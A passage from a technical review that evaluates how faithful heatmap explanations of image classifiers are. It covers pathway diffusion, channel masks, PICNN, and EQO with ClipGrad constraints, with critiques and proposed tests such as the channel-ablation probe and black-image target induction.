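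The two definitions can agree. In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), the filters with the largest activations for cats also contributed most to the class "cat", and the same was true for dogs. But *Convolution-Weight-Distribution Assumption* (2020) compared several measures of importance used for pruning, and in some layers of VGG16 a filter was important by one measure and redundant by another. A tester therefore has to specify the measure, since a different one may produce a different mask.

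The mask guarantees the overlap. If it keeps ten channels in a layer, every other pathway there has zero intensity, so the ten largest pathways lead to those ten channels, provided their intensities are positive. The same would be true of a network with random weights, or of a mask with ten arbitrary channels. Lyu and colleagues say they use the mask to keep the pathways consistent with the classification, and it does so by construction. A masked heatmap can still be right or wrong about the pixels, because the mask doesn't determine which pixels reach the chosen channels.

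Only the unmasked comparison can provide evidence, and that evidence is correlational. The pathways and the channel activations both depend on which neurons were active in the same run of the network. A channel that is active at many positions tends to have a high total activation and also lets pathways through at many positions. The two rankings could therefore agree even if the top channels had no influence on the class.

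An intervention could settle this. Lyu and colleagues write that the pathways make it possible to test causal components, but they report no interventions, such as removing pixels, ablating channels or randomising weights.

### The Grad-CAM comparison and the class-separation test

Lyu and colleagues compared their pathway heatmaps with Grad-CAM on 12 CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and horses. Grad-CAM produced the same map for every picture, a result they called obviously wrong, while the pathway heatmaps appeared to mark the right regions. They judged the maps by eye, so the comparison is evidence that the pathway heatmaps are plausible, not that they are faithful to the classifier.

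The comparison is also weak evidence about Grad-CAM. Because the pictures are only 32 pixels wide, the last convolutional layer was too small, so the researchers used an earlier layer with an 8 by 8 grid. Activations in that layer should differ between a cat and a horse, so 12 identical maps may indicate a problem with the set-up. For example, Grad-CAM gives a blank map whenever its weighted sum is negative everywhere.

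In their other main experiment, they tested whether pathways differ between classes. For each of 60 pictures, six from each CIFAR-10 class, they calculated the share of pixels with a large pathway to each of the 5,696 channels in the 18 layers. They then ran an analysis of variance. The F statistic, which compares the variation between classes with the variation within them, was 2.98, above the 2.08 needed for significance at the 5% level. In a standard analysis with one number per picture, this would mean that class accounts for about 35% of the variation, compared with about 15% expected by chance. The paper does not explain how they reduced the 5,696 values per picture to one F.

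A significant F shows that the pathways differ between classes, but they could differ without explaining any prediction. Photographs of ships and frogs differ in colour and background, and so does the record of which neurons are active. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, tested how much information this record contains by setting all active neurons in a layer to the same value and the inactive ones to zero. When they did this in the last convolutional layer of a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy stayed close to the original. The diffusion method copies this record from the clean image, so its pathways could separate the classes even if the rest of the calculation added nothing.

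A further experiment by Lyu and colleagues suggests that pathways reflect a picture's content more than the network's prediction. They rotated pictures until the network changed its label, then compared each rotated picture's pathway with those of the original and of a picture from the newly predicted class. In 297 such groups, the rotated pictures' pathways were generally closer to those of the originals. This is a reason not to treat class separation as evidence about individual predictions. It does not prove the pathways wrong, because early layers respond to what is in a picture whatever the final label.

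### What adding 1 to the weights does

Lyu and colleagues say that the added 1 makes the pathway grow from layer to layer. They do not analyse its other effects, so the derivation below is original to this report.

Without the added 1, the calculation would have a clear meaning. A pixel's value at an active neuron would be the pixel multiplied by the product of the weights along each open route, summed over all the routes. Adding up these values for all pixels, plus a share from the biases, would give the neuron's activation. Adding 1 to every weight changes the product along a route with two weights to

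$$(1+w_1)(1+w_2) = 1 + w_1 + w_2 + w_1w_2$$

and only the last term is part of the network's own calculation. With weights of 0.1 and −0.02, the true product is −0.002, so a positive pixel value lowers the later neuron's activation. The diffusion method gives 1.1 × 0.98 = 1.078 and counts the route as positive. It does this for every route on which all the weights are above −1, so it cannot show suppression or cancellation.

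The added 1 can also be much larger than the weights. Suppose a neuron receives 64 inputs of intensity 1, and all its weights are between −0.02 and 0.02. Before masking, its output is between 64 × 0.98 = 62.72 and 64 × 1.02 = 65.28, which is within 2% of 64 whether the filter is trained or random.

The record of active neurons has a much larger effect because it can change 64 to 0. If one channel is active at four positions and another at three, the first has an intensity of at least 250.88 and the second at most 195.84, so no weights in this range could reverse their order. The method may therefore depend on the trained model mostly through the masks.

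The range of ±0.02 is an assumption, but the blog post *inspecting model weights* gives figures for a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. The last column of the table shows how much the sum at one position typically varies between filters, as a share of its average. This calculation assumes equal inputs and independent weights with an average near zero.

| Layer | Inputs at one position | Standard deviation of weights | Range of weights | Typical variation |
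|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 3 | 0.207 | −0.67 to 0.61 | 12% |
| Last convolutional | 512 | 0.0085 | −0.09 to 0.29 | 0.04% |

The assumed range is far too narrow for the first layer, where the trained weights clearly matter. In the last layer, it covers about two standard deviations on either side of zero, and the sum varies even less than in the example because positive and negative weights largely cancel. Even if 64 weights varied as much as those in the first layer, their sum would typically vary by only 2.6%. The conclusion therefore seems to hold beyond the first layer, but the exact figures will differ for Lyu and colleagues' model because they used a different copy of VGG16 and trained it further.

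Small differences can still determine a ranking. At any one position, adding 1 to every weight raises all the channels by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. In the deepest layer, a CIFAR-10 picture has shrunk to a single position, and a channel is either active or not. If more than ten are active, the weights determine which ten pathways are largest. A near-complete overlap in that layer would then be evidence that the trained weights contribute to the ranking.

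Jung and colleagues studied a version that replaces every trained weight with 1, so that it counts the open routes from the picture to each neuron. For VGG16 on ImageNet, they used Kendall's tau to compare the order of these counts with the order of the activations. Tau is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.58 to 0.92 after the ReLUs of the convolutional layers, but stayed within 0.07 of zero before them. In a CIFAR-10 network with the same pattern, they attributed the high values to neurons whose path count and activation are both zero. Path counts can therefore appear to match the activations well when the match is mostly in which neurons are inactive.

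Path counts can also produce convincing heatmaps. Jung and colleagues used them in place of activations in Grad-CAM, then tested the maps on pictures made of four ImageNet photographs in a square. With VGG16, the map highlighted the photograph of the target class most strongly 95.6% of the time, compared with 97.0% for ordinary Grad-CAM and 25% for guessing. The maps did worse when the researchers removed pixels. The four-photograph test shows that a heatmap can mark the right object with much less information about the activations, but not that the masks are enough on their own, because the method still used trained weights to set each channel's importance for the class.

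A tester can check the effect of the added 1 by running the method twice more on the same images. In the first extra run, the tester sets all trained weights to zero before adding the 1, and keeps the masks. If the largest pathways still cover the important channels, the overlap does not depend on the trained weights in the pathway calculation. In the second, the tester uses the trained weights without adding 1, so the pathways are calculated from the network's own arithmetic.

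### A fair test of the mask

A mask could improve a heatmap even if it kept the wrong channels. For example, removing most of the channels might simply remove noise. To find out whether the choice of channels matters, a tester can make four heatmaps for each image:

- one with no mask
- one with the channels that are important for the predicted class
- one with a random mask that keeps the same number of active channels in each layer
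- one with the channels that are important for another class

Channel importance has to be defined first. One option is the average drop in the class logit when only that channel is set to zero, measured on separate images of the class. All four heatmaps should use the same layer and the same record of active neurons. They should also keep the same number of channels, except for the version without a mask, which keeps them all.

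The choice of the other class matters because two classes may use nearly the same channels. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that the overlap between circuits for different categories ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%. If the masks for "cat" and "dog" share 90% of their channels, similar scores for their heatmaps provide little information. Reporting the overlap and including both a similar class and a very different one avoids this problem.

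A tester should not score the heatmaps with the same test used to choose the mask. If the tester selected channels by ablating them, a score based on ablating the same channels would favour the important-channel mask. Zhang and McMillan's probe, for example, selects channels that support the clean prediction, sets them to zero during an insertion test, and measures the share of the heatmap's original insertion score that remains. It could be a useful test for a mask chosen by activation, but a mask chosen by ablation would probably contain many of the channels that the probe sets to zero.

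Removing pixels and filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels is a more independent test, though it measures only output faithfulness. The tester should run it on the full classifier, with no channels masked, because that is the classifier the heatmap is supposed to explain. A masked network can behave very differently. In the study of category circuits, the median circuit's category score peaked at 188% of the full network's, with about 13% of the connections left.

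The scores should be compared image by image. Suppose one image has a deletion score of 0.20 with the important-channel mask and 0.25 with a random mask, and another has scores of 0.60 and 0.64. The important-channel mask is better on both images, by 0.05 and 0.04, but a comparison of two separate groups of images could hide this effect because the images themselves differ by about 0.4. Each image's random-mask score should be an average over many random masks.

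Pairing also reduces the number of images needed. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, about 200 images give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.02 at the 5% level. With 12 images, the average difference would have to be about 0.09 for the same chance of detection.

| Result for the important-channel mask | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Better than no mask, but no better than a random mask | Removing channels helps, whichever ones they are |
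| Better than a random mask, but no better than another class's mask | The mask keeps channels that matter for many classes |
| Better than all three | The choice of channels for this class improves the heatmap |
| Worse than no mask | The mask removes channels that carry useful evidence |

Lyu and colleagues did not run a comparison like this, so there is no evidence yet that their mask makes the heatmaps more faithful.

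The same test would suit other methods that restrict a heatmap to selected neurons, such as the pathway gradient of Khakzar and colleagues. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* describes another such method, which multiplies the picture by the combined weights of the selected path without adding 1 to them. In one example, the network mislabelled a picture of a mantis as a prison, and the method marked one region that supported "mantis" and another that supported "prison". Such methods avoid the problem with the added 1, but a tester still has to show that the selected neurons give a better map than other neurons would.

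### Class-specific filters built in by training

The masks discussed so far leave the classifier unchanged. Another approach is to train a new classifier in which each filter mainly serves one or a few classes, so the mask is built in. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) lists such filters among the ways to make a network interpretable from the start.

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) introduced filters that learn their classes during training. Their network has a gate with a value between 0 and 1 for each pair of filter and class. In some rounds of training, the gates for the image's true class multiply the outputs of the last convolutional layer, so the network has to classify the image mainly with that class's filters. In the other rounds and after training,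 the network runs without the gates.

They then removed filters from two CIFAR-10 networks. The specially trained network could no longer recognise planes without its "plane" filters. An ordinary network still could after losing the 10% of filters that were most active for planes. This suggests that the special training made the filters more necessary, but they selected filters using the gates in the first network and activation in the second. Selecting filters by ablation might have identified a set whose removal did more damage to the ordinary network.

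Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *PICNN*, replaced the gates with probabilities. For each image, the program draws a mask of zeros and ones for the last convolutional layer, in which filter i has a probability p of being kept for class y. The same classifier then makes one prediction from all the filters and one from the kept filters, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = H(y, \hat y_{\text{all}}) + \lambda H(y, \hat y_{\text{kept}})$$

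where H is the cross-entropy with the true label and λ, usually 2, sets the weight of the masked prediction.

Choosing a channel mask using the true label can reveal that label, which may have happened with GEN-CNP's class pathways. When Guo and colleagues chose masks this way, the second loss quickly fell to zero, so they drew the class from the network's prediction instead.

The table shows the test accuracy Guo and colleagues measured with all filters, with only the filters for one class, and with those filters removed. The network is ResNet-18 for the first three datasets and EfficientNet-B0 for the last. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and the PASCAL data contain six kinds of animal.

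| Dataset | Training | All filters | Class filters only | Class filters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.2% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PICNN | 95.1% | 94.8% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 75.5% | 3.9% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | PICNN | 72.4% | 70.7% | 13.1% |
| TinyImageNet | Standard | 61.9% | 1.0% | 61.9% |
| TinyImageNet | PICNN | 55.5% | 51.4% | 8.2% |
| PASCAL animals | Standard | 94.2% | 88.9% | 94.0% |
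| PASCAL animals | PICNN | 94.0% | 93.7% | 87.3% |

On the first three datasets, the class filters in PICNN are nearly sufficient, and removing them greatly reduces accuracy. On the PASCAL animals they are sufficient but hardly necessary, since the network is still 87.3% accurate without them. The standard networks used random assignments of filters to classes, so their rows show the effect of a random mask. A mask chosen by ablation would be a stricter comparison and would show how much class structure the standard network already had.

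The new structure can also reduce accuracy. PICNN lost 3.1 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 6.4 on TinyImageNet, and Liang and colleagues' ResNet18 fell from 69.76% to 67.84% on ImageNet.

These results describe only the retrained networks. Suppose a hospital wants to know why its existing classifier flagged an X-ray. A heatmap from a PICNN version could be perfectly faithful to that version and still be wrong about the hospital's classifier, even if both gave the same answer. One classifier might use the lesion and the other a mark in the corner. Someone still choosing a classifier can weigh the PICNN's clearer structure against any loss of accuracy.

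Classifiers with built-in structure also need testing. PICNN assigns classes only to filters in one late layer, so it does not show which pixels or earlier channels activate those filters. Guo and colleagues still used Grad-CAM to see what the filters responded to.

*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to the whole depth of the network. It describes a network whose features change gradually from layer to layer. A simple average of the channels in its second-to-last layer is provably identical to the Grad-CAM map, so no separate heatmap calculation is needed. But Grad-CAM can be unfaithful, so the average map still needs the same tests as any other heatmap.

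## Comparing heatmaps optimised with and without limits on hidden activity

A channel mask fixes which channels an explanation can use. A less rigid approach is to search for the best heatmap while limiting how far the network's hidden activity can move from its state on the clean image. Zhang and McMillan ran the same search with and without such a limit. The unlimited search produced heatmaps with higher insertion scores, but mostly by rerouting the prediction through channels that had done little to support it on the clean image.

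### Adversarial patterns in optimised masks

Searching for the best mask is much like an adversarial attack, which computes small changes to a picture that make a network give a chosen label. If the search can adjust every pixel separately, it may find a pattern in a photograph of a lizard that the network labels "limousine".

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) showed how easily this happens in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They started with a blank grey picture and used a program to restore colour values from a photograph until the network predicted the class it had scored lowest for that photograph. This worked for all 1,000 ImageNet pictures they tried on each of four networks.

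Their own method, FGVis, limits the hidden activations during the search. If h is a neuron's activation on the clean image and h̃ its activation on the masked one, then for a ReLU neuron the limit is

$$0 \le \tilde h \le h$$

An inactive neuron therefore has to stay inactive, and an active one can become weaker but not stronger. FGVis applies this limit by setting a neuron's gradient to zero whenever its activation is outside the range. It doesn't clamp the activations, because that would change the network being explained. With this filter, the search reached the least likely class for two of the 1,000 pictures on VGG16 and for none on the other three networks.

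Earlier methods had avoided adversarial patterns by using coarse or smooth masks, which cannot show fine detail. FGVis can mask each colour channel of each pixel by a different amount. Its maps of school buses kept the yellow, while its maps of minivans mostly kept edges. To check this, Wagner and colleagues swapped the colour channels of the photographs. Only 8.3% of the school buses kept their label after a swap, compared with 83.3% of the minivans. The test used just 42 buses and 21 minivans, but it is a good one because it changes the pictures without using the maps.

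Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, used a penalty instead of a filter. Their program looks for a small change to the picture that makes the network abandon its label, and the heatmap shows where the change is largest. It minimises

$$(M(x') - T)^2 + \lambda'\sum_{l}\|h^l(x') - h^l(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|x'-x\|^2$$

where x′ is the altered picture, M is the lead of the original class over its closest rival, T is a negative target for that lead, and h^l is the hidden activity in layer l. The middle term is the limit on hidden activity. Elliott and colleagues also ran the search without this term. The penalised maps had better insertion and deletion scores, and the error in locating objects fell from 0.46 to 0.43. The gain in locating objects is weak evidence, since it measures overlap with a box around the object,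 and half of the test images had also helped them choose which layers to penalise.

This search never optimises the insertion score, so a limit can improve that score by steering the search away from tiny changes that only an attacker would make. When a program optimises the insertion score directly, a limit will usually lower the score because it leaves the program fewer options.

### Optimising the insertion curve

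Zhang and McMillan call their search Ensemble Quantile Optimization, or EQO. It looks for five masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the picture. For a mask m that should keep a share q, it replaces the hidden pixels with a random solid colour r and minimises

$$-f_c\big(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot r\big) + \beta\,A_q(m)$$

where f_c is the logit of the class predicted on the clean image, A_q is a penalty on the area that the mask keeps, and β is 0.1. The program works from the smallest mask to the largest, with 100 steps for each, and every mask has to contain the one before it. The average of the five masks is the heatmap.

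If the masks contained only zeros and ones, a pixel in the smallest mask would be in all five and score 1. A pixel first appearing in the 50% mask would be in three of them and score 0.6. Restoring the pixels from highest score to lowest would then follow the order that the search had optimised. The real masks are soft, with values between 0 and 1, because a version with hard masks did much worse.

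Nesting the masks makes a large difference to the insertion score. With the limit on hidden activity in place, EQO scored 0.512 on VGG16. Replacing its five nested masks with a single mask and a simple penalty on its area gave 0.464 at best. Removing the area penalty altogether gave 0.127, because the search could then reveal the whole image without ranking the pixels.

Optimising directly for the deletion score also failed. It produced a deletion score of 0.489, where lower is better, compared with 0.117 for the version optimised for insertion.

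EQO maximises the logit, but the test measures the probability. Because the logit has no upper limit, the search can keep amplifying hidden activity long after the probability is close to its maximum of 1. This may help explain the very large activations EQO produces when hidden activity is not limited.

### The ClipGrad rule

The limit that Zhang and McMillan added is called ClipGrad. It filters the gradients that flow back through the network during the search. Let γ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden activation h̃. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction to the gradient, so a negative γ means that the next update would raise the activation, and a positive γ means that it would lower it. The strict version, value matching or VM, replaces γ with

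$$\gamma_{\mathrm{VM}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \gamma \le 0 \text{ and } \tilde h > h\\ 0 & \text{if } \gamma > 0 \text{ and } \tilde h \le h\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

VM blocks an update that would push the activation further from its clean value h and allows one that would bring it back. A looser version, inactivated binary matching or IBM, only stops neurons that were silent on the clean image from becoming more active:

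$$\gamma_{\mathrm{IBM}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \gamma \le 0 \text{ and } h \le 0\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Two other versions each use half of VM. Inactivated value matching (IVM) blocks increases above the clean value, and activated value matching (AVM) blocks decreases below it. The table shows how all these rules, and the FGVis filter, apply to a few cases.

| Clean activation | Current activation | Update would | VM | IBM | IVM | AVM | FGVis |
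|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Raise it | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 | 3 | Raise it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 5 | 3 | Lower it | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| 5 | 6 | Raise it | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 | 6 | Lower it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

Oddly, once an activation has risen above its clean value, the FGVis filter also blocks the updates that would bring it back down, as the last row shows.

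VM follows from adding a penalty to the loss. Suppose the penalty for each neuron is the distance |h̃ − h|, multiplied by the size of the neuron's gradient, |γ|, which the calculation treats as a constant. The total gradient is then

$$\gamma + |\gamma|\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde h - h)$$

If the clean activation is 2, the current one is 3 and γ is −0.4, the total is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0 and the update stops. If γ is 0.4, the total is 0.8, double the original gradient. The multiplier |γ| should give important neurons more protection, but it cancels out, so VM applies the same rule to every neuron.

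ClipGrad does not change the forward pass, so it cannot guarantee that activations stay near their clean values. Each pixel affects many neurons, so an update from one neuron's gradient can brighten a pixel and so raise the activation of another neuron whose own gradient the filter has set to zero.

The filter works best when it covers the early layers. On VGG16, Zhang and McMillan measured the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed activity in the last convolutional block, where 1 means that the two patterns are proportional. The similarity was 0.688 with the filter on every convolutional layer, 0.681 with it on layers 1 to 16 only, and 0.603 with it on layers 16 to 30 only. Filtering only layers 16 to 30 also gave the lowest insertion score, 0.430. Changes in early layers affect all the later ones, so a filter near the output acts after the changes have already spread.

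### Removing the channels that supported the clean prediction

An insertion score can be high even if the prediction recovers through different channels from those the classifier used on the original image. Zhang and McMillan tested for this by removing the channels that the original prediction depended on most and measuring how much of the insertion score remained.

1. Run the clean image through the network and record the probability of the top class.
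2. In the last block of convolutional features, set each channel to zero in turn. Keep the channel whose removal lowers the probability most at zero.
3. Repeat step 2 with the remaining channels until the probability is half its original value or less. The removed channels form the set S.
4. Run the insertion test on the heatmap in the ordinary way.
5. Run it again with the channels in S at zero throughout.

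The probe is the ratio of the two scores:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Ins}_{S\to 0}}{\mathrm{Ins}}$$

The set S is fixed for each image, so every heatmap for that image is tested in the same way. In the two-channel network from the first section, the dog logit is A + B, with A = 5 and B = 0 on the clean image, and S contains only A. If a partly hidden picture restores the logit through A, removing A reduces the logit to 0 and the ratio is 0. If it restores the logit through B, removing A leaves the logit unchanged and the ratio is 1.

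The main test used 3,000 ImageNet images for each of two networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. On VGG16, unconstrained EQO had an insertion score of 0.729 and a ρ of 0.793, so a score of about 0.729 × 0.793 ≈ 0.58 remained after the supporting channels were removed. VM had an insertion score of 0.512 and a ρ of 0.360, which left about 0.512 × 0.360 ≈ 0.18. Removing the channels widened unconstrained EQO's lead from 0.22 to about 0.4.

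These products are approximate because they were calculated from averages rather than for each image. For example, if one image has an insertion score of 0.9 and a ρ of 0.9, and another has 0.5 for both, the average of the surviving scores is 0.53, but multiplying the averages gives 0.49. The difference between 0.58 and 0.18 is too large for this approximation to explain.

It also does not come simply from losing some channels. When Zhang and McMillan removed the same number of randomly chosen channels, the average ρ was about 0.995, and no method fell below 0.993. However, this control is weak because the random sets could include inactive channels.

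### Ordinary heatmaps also pass the probe

The table gives ρ for the versions of EQO, several methods from earlier sections, and RISE, which scores pixels by showing the network many randomly masked copies of the picture. The last two columns give the cosine similarity in the last block, averaged over the pictures in the insertion test.

| Heatmap | ρ, VGG16 | ρ, ResNet50 | Similarity, VGG16 | Similarity, ResNet50 |
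|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.793 | 0.822 | 0.344 | 0.592 |
| EQO with AVM | 0.424 | 0.413 | 0.628 | 0.766 |
| EQO with IBM | 0.423 | 0.458 | 0.658 | 0.757 |
| EQO with IVM | 0.365 | 0.417 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| EQO with VM | 0.360 | 0.422 | 0.688 | 0.758 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.388 | 0.433 | 0.537 | 0.701 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 0.368 | 0.408 | 0.583 | 0.661 |
| RISE | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.561 | 0.654 |
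| Integrated gradients | 0.357 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.485 |
| Input gradient | 0.339 | 0.350 | 0.370 | 0.546 |

Unconstrained EQO scores far above every other method. VM scores about the same as RISE, a method that doesn't use the network's internals. The limit on hidden activity therefore corrects a fault caused by the aggressive search, but on this measure it does not make the heatmaps better than ordinary ones.

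A heatmap is suspect when it has both a high insertion score and a high ρ. A low ρ alone doesn't show that a heatmap is good. The input gradient has the lowest ρ on VGG16, but its insertion score is poor. A bad ranking can restore the object slowly and still rely on the usual channels once the object appears.

The looser IBM rule restrains only neurons that were silent on the clean image, but it still lowers ρ on VGG16 from 0.793 to 0.423, most of the drop to 0.360 under VM. Much of the rerouting therefore probably runs through silent neurons that the search has activated, as happens when some pruning methods look for a pathway. Counting the newly active neurons would show whether this is right, since a high ρ could also arise if the search amplified channels that were already weakly active.

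The size of the insertion advantage depends on the pictures. On 500 photographs from CUB-200, the collection of birds, VGG16 gave these results:

| Heatmap | Insertion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.783 | 0.736 |
| EQO with IBM | 0.764 | 0.459 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.743 | 0.482 |
| EQO with VM | 0.735 | 0.410 |

Here IBM lowers the insertion score by only 0.019 and removes most of the rerouting. The insertion score alone would show almost no difference between the first two rows.

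### Is ρ independent evidence?

ClipGrad is designed to keep hidden activity close to its clean state, so high values in the similarity columns show that the filter worked but are not separate evidence that the heatmap is faithful. An earlier version of the study described preserving activations as a proxy for keeping the same pathway, and the latest version adds ρ to measure what the score depends on.

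The proxy can be badly misleading, as integrated gradients shows on VGG16. Its pictures produce hidden activity even less similar to the clean state than unconstrained EQO's (a cosine of 0.260 against 0.344), yet its ρ is an ordinary 0.357. Scattered pixels disturb the hidden activity without giving the network a new way to reach the same answer. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall strength of the activity. The average squared difference from the clean activations, which includes strength, was 1.173 for integrated gradients, 3.619 for unconstrained EQO and 0.545 for VM.

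Zhang and McMillan describe ρ as independent of ClipGrad's objective, but the two are connected. If the activity in the probed block matched the clean activity exactly, ρ would be at most 0.5, because step 3 chose the set S so that removing it cuts the probability to half or less. A low ρ is still better evidence than high similarity, because ClipGrad does not use S or give its channels special protection. The best reason to trust the probe is that Grad-CAM, RISE and Extremal Perturbations also have low ρ values, although none of them limits hidden activity.

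The probe tests one block at a time and uses zero ablation, because mean ablation added signals resembling real features and produced ratios above 1. To see how much the block and the stopping point matter, Zhang and McMillan repeated the test on 1,000 images with three blocks of VGG16, stopping when the probability had fallen to 75%, 50% or 25% of its clean value. For VM, ρ ranged from 0.209 to 0.588, so a single ρ is hard to interpret without its settings. Unconstrained EQO still had a higher ρ than every other method in all nine combinations, by at least 0.25.

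VGG16's classifier head contains hidden ReLU layers, so removing channels can activate previously inactive neurons there, and these may restore part of the prediction. This can't happen in ResNet50's head, which is a single weighted sum. The gap between unconstrained EQO and VM is almost as large on ResNet50, so compensation in the head can't be the main cause.

No value of ρ marks a pass for a heatmap. The 0.5 in step 3 is a rule for when to stop choosing channels. The classifier is often less certain about a partly hidden picture than about the clean one, so removing the same channels can disrupt its classification of the partly hidden picture more.

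### Making a class appear on a black image

The black-image test checks whether a method can produce a prediction from an image that contains no evidence for it. Wagner and colleagues had used it for FGVis, and Zhang and McMillan applied it to EQO. They gave the search a completely black image and a target class, and let it replace any part of the black with grey. A trial counted as target induction if the network's top prediction for the final image was the target class. They repeated this for all 999 classes other than the one the network already predicted for the black image.

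The table shows how often the search succeeded. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a small version of a modern convolutional network.

| Network | Unconstrained | AVM | IVM | IBM | VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.8% | 93.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| VGG16 | 94.7% | 95.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 97.9% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet50 | 97.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 100% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

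On VGG16, the unconstrained search could make the network classify inputs containing only black and grey as about 946 of the 999 classes, compared with one class when the search used VM.

The AVM results show why more than one check is needed. On VGG16, AVM's ρ is 0.424, practically the same as IBM's 0.423, so a tester who relied on the probe would treat the two as equals. Yet AVM induced 95.2% of the targets, slightly more than the search with no limit. AVM only stops activations from falling below their clean values. In a photograph, this lower limit protects the channels that support the prediction, and the insertion score continues to depend on them. A black image has far less activity to protect, and AVM sets no upper limit on activations.

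High similarity to the clean hidden activity also cannot replace the black-image test. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, AVM kept hidden activity closer to the clean state than any other version did, but it still induced more than a fifth of the classes.

Nobody has a full explanation for AVM's uneven results. It fails on AlexNet and VGG16, where each layer feeds only the next, and succeeds on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, which have parallel branches. Zhang and McMillan suggest that connections that bypass a layer can weaken the effect of a one-sided rule. ConvNeXt-Tiny has such connections too, so they conclude that the activation function and the way each layer rescales its values also matter.

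This test has limits, and failing it is more informative than passing it. A search that can draw a convincing "limousine" in grey and black can produce evidence that isn't in the image, but this doesn't mean that it did so for a particular photograph. VM passes partly by design, because a black image does not support the requested class, and any rule that keeps hidden activity near its state on that image will make the class hard to produce.

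The FGVis filter does equally well here. When Zhang and McMillan put it into EQO, it induced 0.1% of targets on each of the four older networks. They did not compare it with VM on ρ or on insertion, so there is no evidence that VM's more careful rule gives more faithful heatmaps than the 2019 FGVis rule.

FGVis had good deletion scores in the original study, such as 0.064 on VGG16 compared with 0.098 for RISE (lower is better). But Wagner and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper. Zhang and McMillan recalculated all the scores in their own comparison tables, so that every method in a table was tested on the same images with the same settings.

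### Results on newer networks

Zhang and McMillan used 500 images for ConvNeXt-Tiny. This network has no ReLUs. It uses GELU, a smooth activation function that lets small negative values through, so they adapted IBM to treat any value of zero or below as inactive.

| Heatmap | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ρ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.791 | 0.279 | 0.865 | 0.294 |
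| EQO with IBM | 0.606 | 0.119 | 0.573 | 0.685 |
| EQO with AVM | 0.588 | 0.130 | 0.524 | 0.766 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.588 | 0.229 | 0.553 | 0.728 |
| RISE | 0.541 | 0.240 | 0.514 | 0.713 |
| EQO with IVM | 0.518 | 0.133 | 0.501 | 0.723 |
| EQO with VM | 0.513 | 0.171 | 0.492 | 0.737 |

Unconstrained EQO has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. Restoring its highest-ranked pixels brings the prediction back quickly, but removing them from the photograph weakens the prediction less than removing those of any other map. On this network, the deletion score would have been a reason to suspect the map even without examining the hidden activity. The cause would still have been unclear, because a photograph with two dogs can also give a good insertion score and a poor deletion score.

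IBM does better than Grad-CAM on both insertion and deletion, with a slightly higher ρ. VM has the lowest ρ in the table but also the lowest insertion score. Choosing between them means deciding how much output control to give up for closer agreement with the clean computation, which can't be determined from these figures.

DeiT-Small is a vision transformer, which keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the picture. Zhang and McMillan applied VM to the outputs of the attention modules in all 12 blocks. They also adapted the probe. Instead of removing channels, it masks the patch tokens that best support the clean prediction, then measures how much of the insertion score survives. These are the results for 500 images, with the similarity measured at the last attention module:

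| Heatmap | Token ρ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer Explainability | 0.364 | 0.860 |
| LeGrad | 0.370 | 0.860 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 0.387 | 0.871 |
| EQO with VM | 0.397 | 0.918 |
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.453 | 0.826 |
| SLOC | 0.462 | 0.858 |
| AttnLRP | 0.467 | 0.861 |

VM still improves on the unconstrained search by 0.056 on average (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.083). But two existing methods, SLOC and AttnLRP, have higher values on the token probe than the unconstrained search, so a high value no longer distinguishes that search. Either those methods also reroute, or the probe measures something other than rerouting.

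The second explanation is more likely. Each patch token corresponds to a location in the picture, so masking it removes that location along with whatever the network has computed there. A heatmap that highlights a different but equally useful part of a dog would have a high token ρ without any rerouting. Channels are less affected because each one covers the whole picture.

Zhang and McMillan accept that the token probe separates the methods poorly. For DeiT, they rely mainly on the black-image test and on changes in attention activity, both of which again showed the unconstrained search failing. The attention measurement has the same weakness as before, because it measures one of the quantities that VM restrains.

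### Other explanations for the difference

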